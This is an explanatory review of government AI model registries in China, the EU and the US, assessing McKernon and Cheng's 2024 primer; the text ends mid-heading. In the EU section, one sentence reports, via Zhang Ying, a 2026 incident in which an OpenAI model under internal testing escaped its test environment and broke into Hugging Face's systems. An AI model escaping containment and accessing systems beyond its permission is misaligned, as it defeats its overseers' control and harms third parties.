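# Elliot McKernon and Deric Cheng's review of AI model registries in the US, EU and China

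## The review and what it means by a model registry

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is software that a developer produces by training a large mathematical network on data instead of writing out its rules by hand. A model registry is a government database in which developers must enter their models. China has run one since March 2022, and by early 2024 the European Union and the United States had put comparable duties into their own rules. In March 2024, Deric Cheng and Elliot McKernon compared the three approaches in *AI Model Registries: A Regulatory Review*, a post of a few pages. They predicted that governments would build much of their later AI regulation on these databases.

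### Origin and readers

McKernon and Cheng worked at Convergence Analysis, a research non-profit with a team of about ten that had introduced itself to the public two weeks earlier. It aims to reduce existential risk from AI, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Cheng, the first author, led the governance research and had been a software engineer. McKernon, who has a doctorate in mathematics, wrote up the team's findings for different audiences. The review is a policy primer rather than a legal commentary, and neither man's published biography lists any legal training.

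The review appeared on 22 March 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites where many people who work on AI risk publish. It was the third in a series of about ten posts, each on one topic of AI regulation, and the series was written for policymakers, researchers and anyone else who wanted an overview. On 28 May Convergence Analysis gathered the posts into a single report, Cheng and McKernon's *2024 State of the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2024), where registries take up five pages between a chapter on safety testing and one on incident reporting. In Convergence's announcement, they advised people to read the report topic by topic and warned that it would gradually go out of date. The registry chapter repeats the March post almost word for word, but a few of the small changes matter.

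The post drew little discussion. The Effective Altruism Forum copy had a score of six and three comments, one an automatic summary and two from a single reader, Heramb Podar. LessWrong's page *Convergence Analysis (org)* lists the post with nine points and the full May report with thirty, both without comments. The report reached more people than those threads suggest, if Convergence Analysis' own account is right. In its *Convergence 2024 Impact Review*, the organisation calls the report its most-read publication of the year, without giving a figure, and says that BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, added it to its governance curriculum. It also says that work on the report showed staff how little research existed on model registration, which led to the full registry proposal McKernon and Cheng published with two co-authors that autumn.

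### What counts as a registry

Cheng and McKernon define model registries as centralised government databases for tracking and monitoring AI systems, usually ones already in real-world use. Developers typically have to submit a model before its public release. They expect a basic entry to cover the model's purpose, its computational size and some features of its underlying algorithms. For some registries, developers may also have to provide results on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), a description of the harm the model could do, or safety assessments meant to prove that it will do no harm.

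In the May version, Cheng and McKernon changed the last item to certification that the model has passed such assessments. This is a larger change than the wording suggests, because a developer can always report test results, however bad they are, but can fail to get a certificate.

McKernon and Cheng warn that software engineers also use "model registry" to mean a private store of trained models, which a company keeps so that its developers can track versions and compare training runs. No government is involved in these stores, and they share only a name with the registries in the review.

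The definition depends heavily on the words "typically" and "usually". McKernon and Cheng report that China accepts a filing up to ten days after launch, and the EU database seems to them little more than a contact directory. They also say that requirements and thresholds vary wildly, and that some registries may be open to the public while others serve only regulators. The autumn proposal, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues' *AI Model Registries* (2024), has the same main title but a much stricter definition. It defines a registry as one that covers only the most advanced models, holds both commercial and safety-relevant information, and requires each model to be registered before the public gets access.

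Unlike a registry, a licensing authority can refuse applicants who don't meet a standard. Lawyers need a licence to give legal advice, as *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) points out, and those who fail to qualify may not practise. Registration as Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, describes it in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026) requires only disclosure, so developers don't have to meet a standard or run any particular test. But her proposed scheme would also bar businesses from buying the services of an unregistered model, which means a government could stop a model's deployment by suspending its registration. Registration would be far easier to get than a licence, though losing it would be just as damaging to the developer.

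A registry entry stays on file and somebody has to keep it correct, whereas a duty to give one-off notice, such as telling the police about a march beforehand, ends once the notice is given. McKernon and colleagues want developers to confirm or update their entries twice a year. The American rules of 2023 fall between the two. President Biden's executive order on AI told companies to report to the government on models above a certain size, and to keep reporting. Cheng and McKernon call this registration, while McKernon and colleagues, a few months later, describe it as a duty to notify. The second description seems better, since none of the duties that Cheng and McKernon list creates a database. After a later administration rescinded the order, Hadfield found no registration regime specific to AI in the United States.

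Incident databases record what went wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps both a registry and an incident database for medical devices. A manufacturer lists a pacemaker with the agency because it sells pacemakers. The same pacemaker enters MAUDE, the agency's database of adverse events, only if a doctor, a patient or the manufacturer reports an incident.

Any registry also needs a rule for what counts as one model, because developers alter their models all the time. In a comment on the post, Podar asked who decides when a changed model is a new version. He thought companies were likely to misuse the naming if it were left to them. Cheng and McKernon did not address this in the May version.

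### Where a regulator takes hold

McKernon and Cheng present registries as part of a wider choice that every AI regulator faces about where to intervene in the AI supply chain. They took this idea from *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) by Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Sheehan observes that a government can regulate the training data, the algorithms or the computing power, or it can set requirements for what the finished product does and leave the means to the developer. He found China unusual in its concentration on algorithms. Some companies had to make more than five separate filings for one app because, for example, its recommendation system and its content filter counted as different algorithms.

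Cheng and McKernon distinguish model registries, which regulate individual algorithms or models, from rules that regulate whole companies, access to computing power, or particular uses. American export controls regulate access to computing power by restricting who may buy the most advanced AI chips. They work because American companies hold 95 percent of that market, according to the May report. A law against discrimination by hiring software regulates a use, regardless of who built the software.

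In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) later argued for starting with the company rather than the model. They grant that rules aimed at models have the advantage of putting the burden on developers and leaving everyone else free to use the technology as they like. But the strongest systems now combine several models with other software, so a single model is an increasingly poor target for regulation. Some dangers, such as an employee who sabotages a safety system, are not properties of any model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the rules to any company that spends more than a set amount a year on AI research or computing. This is a serious objection to relying on a model registry alone, but a weaker objection to having one. A regulator who supervises a company still needs to know which models it has released, and Ball and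 Ramakrishnan leave room for requirements that concern models.

In March, McKernon and Cheng followed Sheehan in calling their entry point "algorithms". In May they changed it to "models". The new word suits the American rules, which concern trained models, better than the Chinese ones. In China an AI model is one kind of algorithm among many, and a shopping app's recommendation system needs an entry too. The March text also contradicted itself by putting all registries under the algorithm entry point and then, a few paragraphs later, giving computing power as the entry point for the United States. In May they reclassified computing power as a "method of regulation".

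The muddle involves two separate questions: what a developer has to enter, and what triggers the obligation to enter it. Under the American order, companies reported on models, and the trigger was the amount of computing power. The rest of Cheng and McKernon's review mostly compares triggers.

### Computing power, frontier models and deployment

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to improve its outputs. *Training compute* is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The American threshold was 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that McKernon and Cheng use for comparison, probably took about 10²⁵, a tenth as much.

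FLOP per second, written FLOP/s, is a different unit that measures a machine's speed. The American order used this unit too, for clusters of computers theoretically able to reach 10²⁰ FLOP/s. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. People often confuse the two units. The opening chapter of the May report mistakenly gives the order's threshold for trained models in FLOP/s, though the registry chapter correctly uses FLOP.

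Regulators count training compute because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because, as McKernon and colleagues concede, direct tests of dangerous abilities are still too unreliable to decide who must register. But compute is an input to training, and a model's abilities can be inferred from it with little certainty. Cheng and McKernon overlook this distinction when they write that the United States registers models by their "raw performance metrics".

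Soon after they wrote, training compute became a less reliable measure of a model's ability. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it works on a question, and the computing power it uses while answering does not count towards the training total. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that the smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and they think it unlikely that its training reached 10²⁶ FLOP. They also show that the training total is hard to define, because it is unclear whether it should include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. These choices can put a model above or below the threshold, so a company close to it has a motive to choose its counting method carefully.

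A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Models drop out of the category as better ones appear, so a law with a fixed numerical threshold fits the term poorly. Hadfield also uses "frontier" to mean the point beyond which governments no longer know what developers have built, a sense that fits registries well. In her view, a threshold should mark that point, which need not be where danger begins.

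*Public deployment* means giving people outside the developer access to a model, whether directly, as with a chatbot, or through other companies' software. The definitions of a registry in the review and the autumn proposal both depend on this term. Under either definition, a developer that trains a powerful model and uses it only in-house would have nothing to register. The American order applied at an earlier stage, since companies were asked about training they were still planning.

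### Three triggers

China, as Cheng and McKernon describe it, registers algorithms by their influence on the public, starting with those that can shape opinion or mobilise people and later adding those that generate content. The EU registers AI systems by use, covering uses that its AI Act classes as high-risk, for example in education. The United States chose a threshold of computing power that no existing model had reached. Cheng and McKernon read each choice as a sign of the government's main concern. In China that is keeping algorithms in line with the Communist Party's political and social aims, and in the EU it is citizens' rights. For the United States they name two competing aims, to control the risks and spread of frontier models and to avoid slowing their development. These readings are plausible, and Cheng and McKernon hedge several of them with "appears". But in the opening chapter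 of the May report they also say that governments regulate where they have influence and where enforcement is easy, and they explain the American interest in computing power partly by the fact that the leading chip companies are American. A government's choice of what to register may therefore depend as much on what it can check as on what it wants.

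## China: registration by influence on the public

China's registry is based on three sets of rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, issued with other agencies between 2021 and 2023. The first set covers recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which posts, videos or search results a user sees. In DigiChina's *Translation* (2022) of these rules, Article 24 requires providers to report their name, the form of their service, the type of algorithm and a self-assessment, among other things. The second set covers "deep synthesis", software that generates or alters text, images, sound or video. Article 19, in AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), requires both providers and the companies that supply their technology to file. Generative AI got its own rules in August 2023.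 Article 17 of AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to carry out a security assessment and to file under the recommendation rules, so it creates no new procedure.

Sheehan, in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces the term "deep synthesis" to a 2020 report by the research institute of the technology company Tencent, which wanted a more neutral term than "deepfake". Tencent's definition included generated text and image enhancement as well as face swaps, and regulators adopted both the term and its broad definition. The rules therefore already covered chatbots when ChatGPT appeared.

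### The trigger

All three sets of rules require services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" to file. The phrase goes back to content-security rules of 2018. Article 2 of those rules, as given in DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), lists forums, blogs, chat rooms, short videos, live streaming and similar services. It also covers any other service that gives the public a channel for opinions or could "incite the public to engage in specific activities". The definition includes no minimum number of users and no measure of the technology's capability.

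In practice the authorities read the phrase broadly enough to include chatbots open to everyone. These are not on the list, and a narrow reading might exclude them because their users talk to a machine and not to each other. In *企业如何正确认识算法备案?*, the Chinese lawyers Wang and Yang advise companies that almost any service offering information to the public may count. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article, Bit Wise found that the filing for generative AI applies to all the usual public chatbots and image generators. A public chatbot therefore has to file even if its model is small.

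Article 2 of the generative AI rules exempts companies, universities and others that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A bank that builds a model to sort its own letters has nothing to file under these rules, and neither does a laboratory that uses its most powerful model only internally. Products sold to other businesses are harder to classify. Baidu has filed its ERNIE model twice, once as the provider of a consumer app and website and once as a supplier of technology to business clients. People in the industry also told Bit Wise of cases suggesting that the authorities sometimes treat a product meant only for businesses as public-facing.

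### Before or after launch

Article 24 requires providers to file within ten working days after a service starts, whereas the review generally describes registration as happening before release. The authorities then have thirty working days to issue a filing number, and under Article 25 they can refuse only if the documents are incomplete. A recommendation algorithm could therefore lawfully run for about eight weeks before it had a number. The same procedure applies to deep synthesis, as the fuller wording of Article 19 in the legal database CYRILLA shows. A provider that doesn't file gets a warning and a deadline, and risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan only if it refuses to comply or the case is serious.

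Cheng and McKernon mention the late deadline but do not discuss how it affects their account. The security assessment partly supports that account, because the 2018 rules require a provider to submit an assessment report before it puts a new service of this kind online. The company may do the assessment itself, but officials review the report, can order a repeat and may inspect the company. As written, the rules therefore give the government an assessment before launch and a registry entry after it.

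### What companies disclose

In August 2022 the CAC published the first thirty filings, including several from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, found that a public entry was usually a single page with six short answers and almost no meaningful detail. For example, the social network Weibo described "hot search", its list of trending topics, as the sum of search, discussion and dissemination popularity, multiplied by an "interaction rate coefficient".

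The registry's website also offered companies a user manual, with screenshots of a much longer form. A company had to name every dataset it had used for training, whether open-source or its own, and say where the data came from. It also had to state whether the algorithm processed biometric or other personal information, and upload a security self-assessment. The public entries include none of this, which Sheehan attributes to concern for trade secrets.

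The manual shows what the form asks for but not what companies wrote in it, so Sheehan and Du leave open whether the self-assessments were thorough or cursory. They found no sign that companies had to hand over their code, though some observers had assumed they did. CAC officials might not have understood the code anyway, since at one meeting ByteDance's staff had to explain their algorithms to them in metaphors and simplified language. In 2022, then, even the confidential part of the registry consisted of companies' statements about themselves, which the regulator had little means of checking.

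### The generative AI filing

For generative AI, officials began trying out the models themselves. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous writer, reconstructed the procedure from official documents, Chinese legal commentary and interviews with several lawyers who had guided companies through it. The interviews took place between April and June 2024, and the lawyers sometimes contradicted each other.

A company usually starts with the ordinary algorithm filing, which the lawyers considered largely a formality. If its product is public-facing, it then goes through a second, much harder filing. Some of the lawyers said the company initiates this filing, while others said it waits for the CAC to request it. In its guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau tells them to contact the provincial internet office and collect a form.

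The company then tests its model and compiles a file containing a security self-assessment, the user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The company also opens test accounts for the officials. The Guangzhou guide asks for accounts with and without the company's additional content moderation, so that officials can see how far the model depends on its filters. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the office is dissatisfied, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model, for example by further training, and submits it again. This may happen several times. The file then goes to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents and the technology again. A company that fails at this stage has to start a new filing, while one that passes receives a number and can release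 its product.

No official source describes the tests, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected them to focus on forbidden content. A draft standard from October 2023, which Sheehan summarises, gives an idea of the criteria. Less than 4 percent of any training dataset could be objectionable, and more than 90 percent of the model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how many sensitive questions a model could refuse, so a developer could not pass by making it refuse them all.

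Cheng and McKernon treat the two filings as one registry, in which generative models "must be similarly filed". This is a correct reading of Article 17, because the published rules don't describe the heavier generative AI filing, which developed in practice. Even specialists disagree on how the filings apply. In Bit Wise's account, the same model typically goes through both. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Fangda Partners writing in the guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, instead divide a product into its components. In their account, the generative part needs the generative AI filing, and the search and ranking algorithms need the algorithm filing. On either account, the review missed the more important half of the system. It describes only the algorithm filing, although its general picture of registration before release fits the generative AI filing better.

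### Registration or licence

Bit Wise quotes two scholars who disagree about whether to call the process registration or licensing. Angela Zhang, drawing on lawyers' observations, writes that many AI firms now only have to register their security assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. Sheehan writes that regulators have run the process "more like a licensing regime", because they withhold acceptance until satisfied that a model is safe and secure.

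The wording of the law supports Zhang. China has long kept such registries for construction projects, books and the colours of cars, and Sheehan himself notes that they are explicitly not licences. The generative AI rules separately mention administrative permits for services that need one under another law, which would be strange if the filing were already a permit. Chinese lawyers also debate the question. Liu (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, reports many disputes over the legal nature of the algorithm filing and proposes treating it as an act with no legal effect of its own.

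The evidence from practice favours Sheehan. The Guangzhou guide refers to approval by the provincial office, which depends on a technical test. Yin and colleagues warn that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, especially those with many users or illegal content. In July 2026, Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026) reported that the CAC had announced completed filings for seven AI services that run on phones, including Apple Intelligence. The announcement cleared the way for Apple to launch these features in China, according to iClarified's *Apple Intelligence Registered for Public Use in China* (2026). If Apple had only had to register, it could have launched first and filed two weeks later.

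For generative AI offered to the public, the filing is therefore in effect a licence, while the algorithm filing remains a registration. The distinction between a filing and a licence still matters to companies, because an authority can refuse a licence, but one of Bit Wise's lawyers pointed out that it is not really possible to fail the Chinese process. The company adjusts its model and tries again, and some may repeat this for a long time.

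### From 302 services to 1,245

By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing, 238 of them that year, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 a year later. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026) gives 1,245 as of 31 October 2026. More services completed the filing in the first ten months of 2026 than in all of 2025.

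Use of a lighter procedure has grown even faster. An application that calls a model someone else has already filed needs only to be registered with the local internet office, and the Guangzhou guide exempts it from the security assessment report. The number of such applications rose from 105 at the end of 2024 to 955 by 31 October 2026. This exemption fits what a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024, that the CAC could not keep up with the filings and was considering reserving the full procedure for riskier models. In August of that year, the head of the CAC promised to streamline the process and reduce its cost to companies.

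These totals don't show how strict the process is, because the CAC publishes only the successes. The number of applicants, the rounds each one needed and the number that gave up are unknown. A rising total may mean easier tests, more applicants or companies that have learned what officials want. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had passed. But academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

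In August 2024 the CAC added 487 deep synthesis algorithms to its algorithm filing list in one batch, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published Seventh CAC Domestic Deep Synthesis Service Algorithm Filing List*. By then, only 190 models in total had completed the generative AI filing. The gap is consistent with the lawyers' view that the generative AI filing is harder, although the algorithm filing also covers more kinds of product.

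In its lists, the CAC now singles out two new kinds of service: AI that runs on the phone itself, such as Apple's, and AI that imitates a human companion. The CAC and four other agencies issued special rules for companion AI in April 2026. A University of Cologne blog describes these as the first national rules of their kind and notes that they treat emotional dependence as a separate risk. The first companion service to complete the filing appears in the list for September and October. According to Yin and colleagues, companion services that pass certain thresholds, such as a million registered users, must also undergo a security assessment.

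### Apple's checks on app developers

App stores do part of the enforcement. Since January 2023, Article 13 of the deep synthesis rules has required them to check an app's filings and security assessments. In August 2023, two weeks before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple reportedly removed more than 100 generative AI apps from its Chinese store (PYMNTS, *Apple Removes Generative AI Apps From China App Store*). In November 2026, Apple made the check systematic with a new compliance page for developers (TechNode, *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China*, 17 November 2026).

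Every developer with an app in Apple's mainland China store must now declare whether the app generates or synthesises content there, for example as a chatbot, an image generator or a tool that alters faces and voices. According to Apple's *View China mainland compliance information*, those who answer yes must enter the filing number and registered name of the language model or algorithm. If the technology belongs to another company, they must also upload an authorisation that names the model, its filing number and the developer, and the owner's name must match the CAC's list. Apple accepts either a model or an algorithm filing number, so its check alone does not show that a public chatbot has completed the more demanding filing.

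A separate declaration covers features that need a security assessment, such as distributing AI-generated content or offering end-to-end encrypted messages. Apple asks for a copy of the assessment report and a screenshot from the government's online platform showing that the app has passed. An app stays out of the Chinese store until Apple has verified the documents, though it can appear in other countries. Apps already on sale have until 31 January 2027 to complete the process. A developer can answer no on the declaration if the features are switched off or blocked in mainland China. A small developer therefore can't reach Chinese iPhone users through the store with an app built on an unfiled model.

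### Control of information and other aims

Cheng and McKernon tentatively read the registry as "first and foremost" a way for the Communist Party to align algorithms with its "political and social agendas". Much evidence supports this reading. The trigger for registration comes from rules on online content, and the agency in charge also polices that content. TechNode's *Regulators prioritize public opinion control as China's new algorithm rules take effect* (2022) reported that, just before the first rules took effect, the agency stressed the duties of companies that can influence public opinion. Article 4 of the generative AI rules requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and every full filing includes a list of blocked keywords. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* likewise infers that the government's top priority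 is controlling information, since providers face lighter advance requirements for other risks.

In his 2023 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan calls information control a central goal of all three sets of rules, but notes that the recommendation rules also contain provisions against excessive price discrimination and for workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. He later traced the protection of workers to a September 2020 magazine report that delivery algorithms were pushing food couriers to run red lights. Advisers who had helped to draft the rules told him that the public outcry over this report was the reason for the worker provisions. The registry also reflects the outcry, as the two big delivery companies emphasise in their public entries that they have relaxed their deadlines. One of them, Meituan, states that its algorithm calculates four delivery times and picks the longest.

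In the same period, however, the police detained leaders of couriers' strikes, and Sheehan regards this combination of protecting and controlling workers as the Party's usual way of dealing with social unrest. The review is therefore right about the order of priorities, and the case for its reading is strongest for the generative AI filing, where officials test a model's outputs. The review is less informative about the algorithm filing, because "political and social agendas" is broad enough to include fair pay for couriers and protection from addictive apps, which governments elsewhere would call labour law and consumer protection.

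## The EU and the US: registration by use and by computing power

A Chinese company must file a chatbot if the public can use it. The EU requires registration only if the provider offers the chatbot for a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act. Annex III covers eight areas, including education, hiring and border control, and names particular uses in each. A system for one of these uses is a *high-risk system*. Its provider must register it and meet many other requirements, such as managing its risks, keeping logs and making human oversight possible.

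### Who must register in the EU

Article 49 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to register itself and the system before launch. Public authorities must also register their use of such a system, but private users don't have to. A job applicant will therefore be able to look up a CV-screening product in the database, but the entry won't show whether a particular private employer uses it. AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is not listed in this database.

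Article 71 of the final Act sets up the database. The Commission runs it, and anyone may search most of it. Cheng and McKernon cite Article 60, which was the provision's number in an earlier draft. In the final Act, Article 60 covers tests of AI systems in real-world conditions.

Systems that help to run critical infrastructure, such as electricity or road traffic, go into national registers instead. Those for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section of the EU database, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The entries there are also shorter. Statewatch's *Annex II*, a marked-up copy of the list of required information, shows that the provider of a police system, for example, doesn't have to describe the data the system uses or how it works, and the police force doesn't have to summarise its assessment of the system's effect on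 fundamental rights.

### More than a contact directory

Annex VIII, again in the Commission's edition, lists thirteen fields for an ordinary high-risk entry. Only the first three are contact details, which doesn't support Cheng and McKernon's view that the database would serve mainly as a contact directory. The provider must state the system's purpose, outline its data and operating logic, say whether it is on the market, withdrawn or recalled, and name the countries where it is available. The provider must also upload the instructions for use and a declaration that the system complies with the Act. Public authorities add summaries of their assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. These summaries may turn out to be the most informative part.

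The database will look more like a product catalogue, with little information for safety researchers. Entries have no fields for test results, training compute, possible harms or the general-purpose model on which the system runs. Most of each entry is the provider's own description. The Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for registrants mention a certificate from an independent testing body only for biometric systems. So Cheng and McKernon underrate the database's contents, but they are right that it adds only a light duty to much heavier ones.

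### What the Digital Omnibus changed

A provider whose system falls into a listed area can conclude that the system is not high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider then avoids the heavier duties but must still register the system. The Commission proposed dropping this requirement in the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amends the AI Act. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the proposal failed. The requirement matters because without an entry, nobody outside the company would know that it had exempted itself.

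The final *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) of the European Parliament and Council calls these entries "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but cuts two fields from them. The deleted fields, recorded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex VIII*, were a short summary of the provider's reasons for claiming an exemption and a list of the countries where the system was available. The public will now see which exemption a provider relies on, but not why the provider thinks it applies. Authorities can request the full assessment. Providers of police and border systems do not have to name the exemption at all. The amendment also mistakenly leaves a reference to one of the deleted fields in Article 49.

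The Omnibus also left it unclear when registration starts. It postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 49 is in the fifth section, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general starting date, 2 August 2026. Henning (2026) pointed out in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that, because of this gap, companies might already have to register.

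The later date is the better reading, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the first section, and no system is legally high-risk until they apply. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, both give 2 December 2027 for the high-risk rules as a whole.

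Companies have nowhere to register yet. Henning reports that the Commission will not set up the database until the second half of 2027, though an apparent trial site is already online, with instructions for proving a company's identity and filling in one form for each system.

The database will not include many of the systems already in use when it opens. Under the amended Act, the high-risk rules apply to a system launched before the starting date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and stays the same may never need an entry. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

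### The duty to notify the Commission of large models

Cheng and McKernon's registry chapter leaves out a separate European duty that applies to models rather than uses. The Act distinguishes general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, from the systems companies build by adding a user interface and other software to them. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

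Article 52, in the Commission's edition, requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. A company may therefore have to notify the Commission before a training run finishes. The notification must include information showing that the model meets the condition. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, but if the Commission disagrees, the model keeps the classification. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, including one that its provider failed to report.

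This omission affects the review's comparison of the three governments. Cheng and McKernon write that the United States ignores specific uses "in contrast to both China and the EU", but the EU had also adopted a compute threshold, at a tenth of the American level. The European Parliament had approved the Act, including this threshold, nine days before the review appeared, so the timing does not explain the omission.

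The Commission has also partly answered Podar's question, raised under the review, about when a changed model counts as a new one. In its 2024 questions and answers on general-purpose models, it said that different stages of a model's development do not count as different models. A company therefore does not have to start over each time it trains a model further.

The Act's coverage of unreleased models is less clear. Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, an article for the Chinese *Internet Law Review*, notes that the Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. She cites a summer 2026 incident in which an OpenAI model under internal testing escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. She considers it open to interpretation whether the Act's duties covered that model. The Act may cover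 more unreleased models than she suggests. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can count as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system for its own use, and the exemption for purely internal processes does not extend to models with systemic risk. Even on this reading, the Act might not cover a model still being tested, as OpenAI's was.

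The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the Commission could not enforce it, though its AI Office received information from providers and discussed compliance with them. Since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's guidance, it can demand information and access to models, impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover and have a model withdrawn. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Zhang, there were more than thirty recipients, and the Commission has not published their names.

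Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. No official list appears to exist as of December 2026, so for now the EU has a confidential file of notifications and no public registry of large models. The file may grow quickly. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months, and that the Commission had not committed to raising the threshold.

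### Section 4.2 of the American order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required companies to give the government information if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. The order defined this as a broadly capable model that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

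Such a company had to keep the Commerce Department informed of its current and planned training, and of how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that are needed to run the model, and how it guarded them against theft. Finally, it had to report its safety measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. Until official testing guidance existed, the company had to report the results of any tests it had already run on matters such as biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and the model's ability to copy itself.

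The order left the Commerce Department to define which models and clusters were large enough to require reporting. Until it did, the thresholds were 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. The owner of a cluster that large had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if the owner trained no models. Such a cluster needs about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in the number format common in training.

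Cheng and McKernon give both of these figures but omit a third. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA or proteins, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the size of AI models, had already found in January 2024 that xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from the Chinese company BioMap, exceeded this threshold about sixfold. The order might not have applied to BioMap, but its model undermines Cheng and McKernon's statement that the order's threshold lay beyond every existing model.

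Training compute triggered the reporting requirement in the US executive order, and a company could work out its compute before it had a model to test. McKernon and Cheng mistook performance for the trigger, though it did appear in the order's definition of a dual-use model and in the test results that companies had to hand over.

The order also covered planned training, so its requirements could take effect before the next generation of models came out, contrary to what Cheng and McKernon wrote. In January 2024, two months before the review, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report to the Commerce Department.

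### From a proposed federal rule to state laws

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring these reports every quarter. Companies would have had to declare any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and any cluster above the threshold, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau could then have sent questions, which companies would have had thirty days to answer. It kept the main thresholds and expected no more than fifteen companies to meet them. The reports would have been confidential, so these records too would have been available only to officials.

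The bureau had not made the rule final when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The US requirement had lasted less than fifteen months. Because it rested on an executive order rather than a new act of Congress, the next president could end it without Congress. As of December 2026, no federal requirement to register or report large models appears to have replaced it.

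California has since adopted the same threshold. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before or when it releases a new model, a developer must publish a report on its own website about the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments. All developers covered by the act must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

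Under SB 53, as Zhang notes, later retraining counts towards the computing power total, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. The large developers must also send the emergency office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments it largely follows the Californian law, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also requires large developers to file a statement about themselves and their owners with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That is the closest American counterpart to a registry, though it registers companies rather than models. Illinois has gone further in that, according to Zhang, its law names the development of a model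 as a trigger, although the main disclosure duties in the state laws still begin at deployment.

### One model under each trigger

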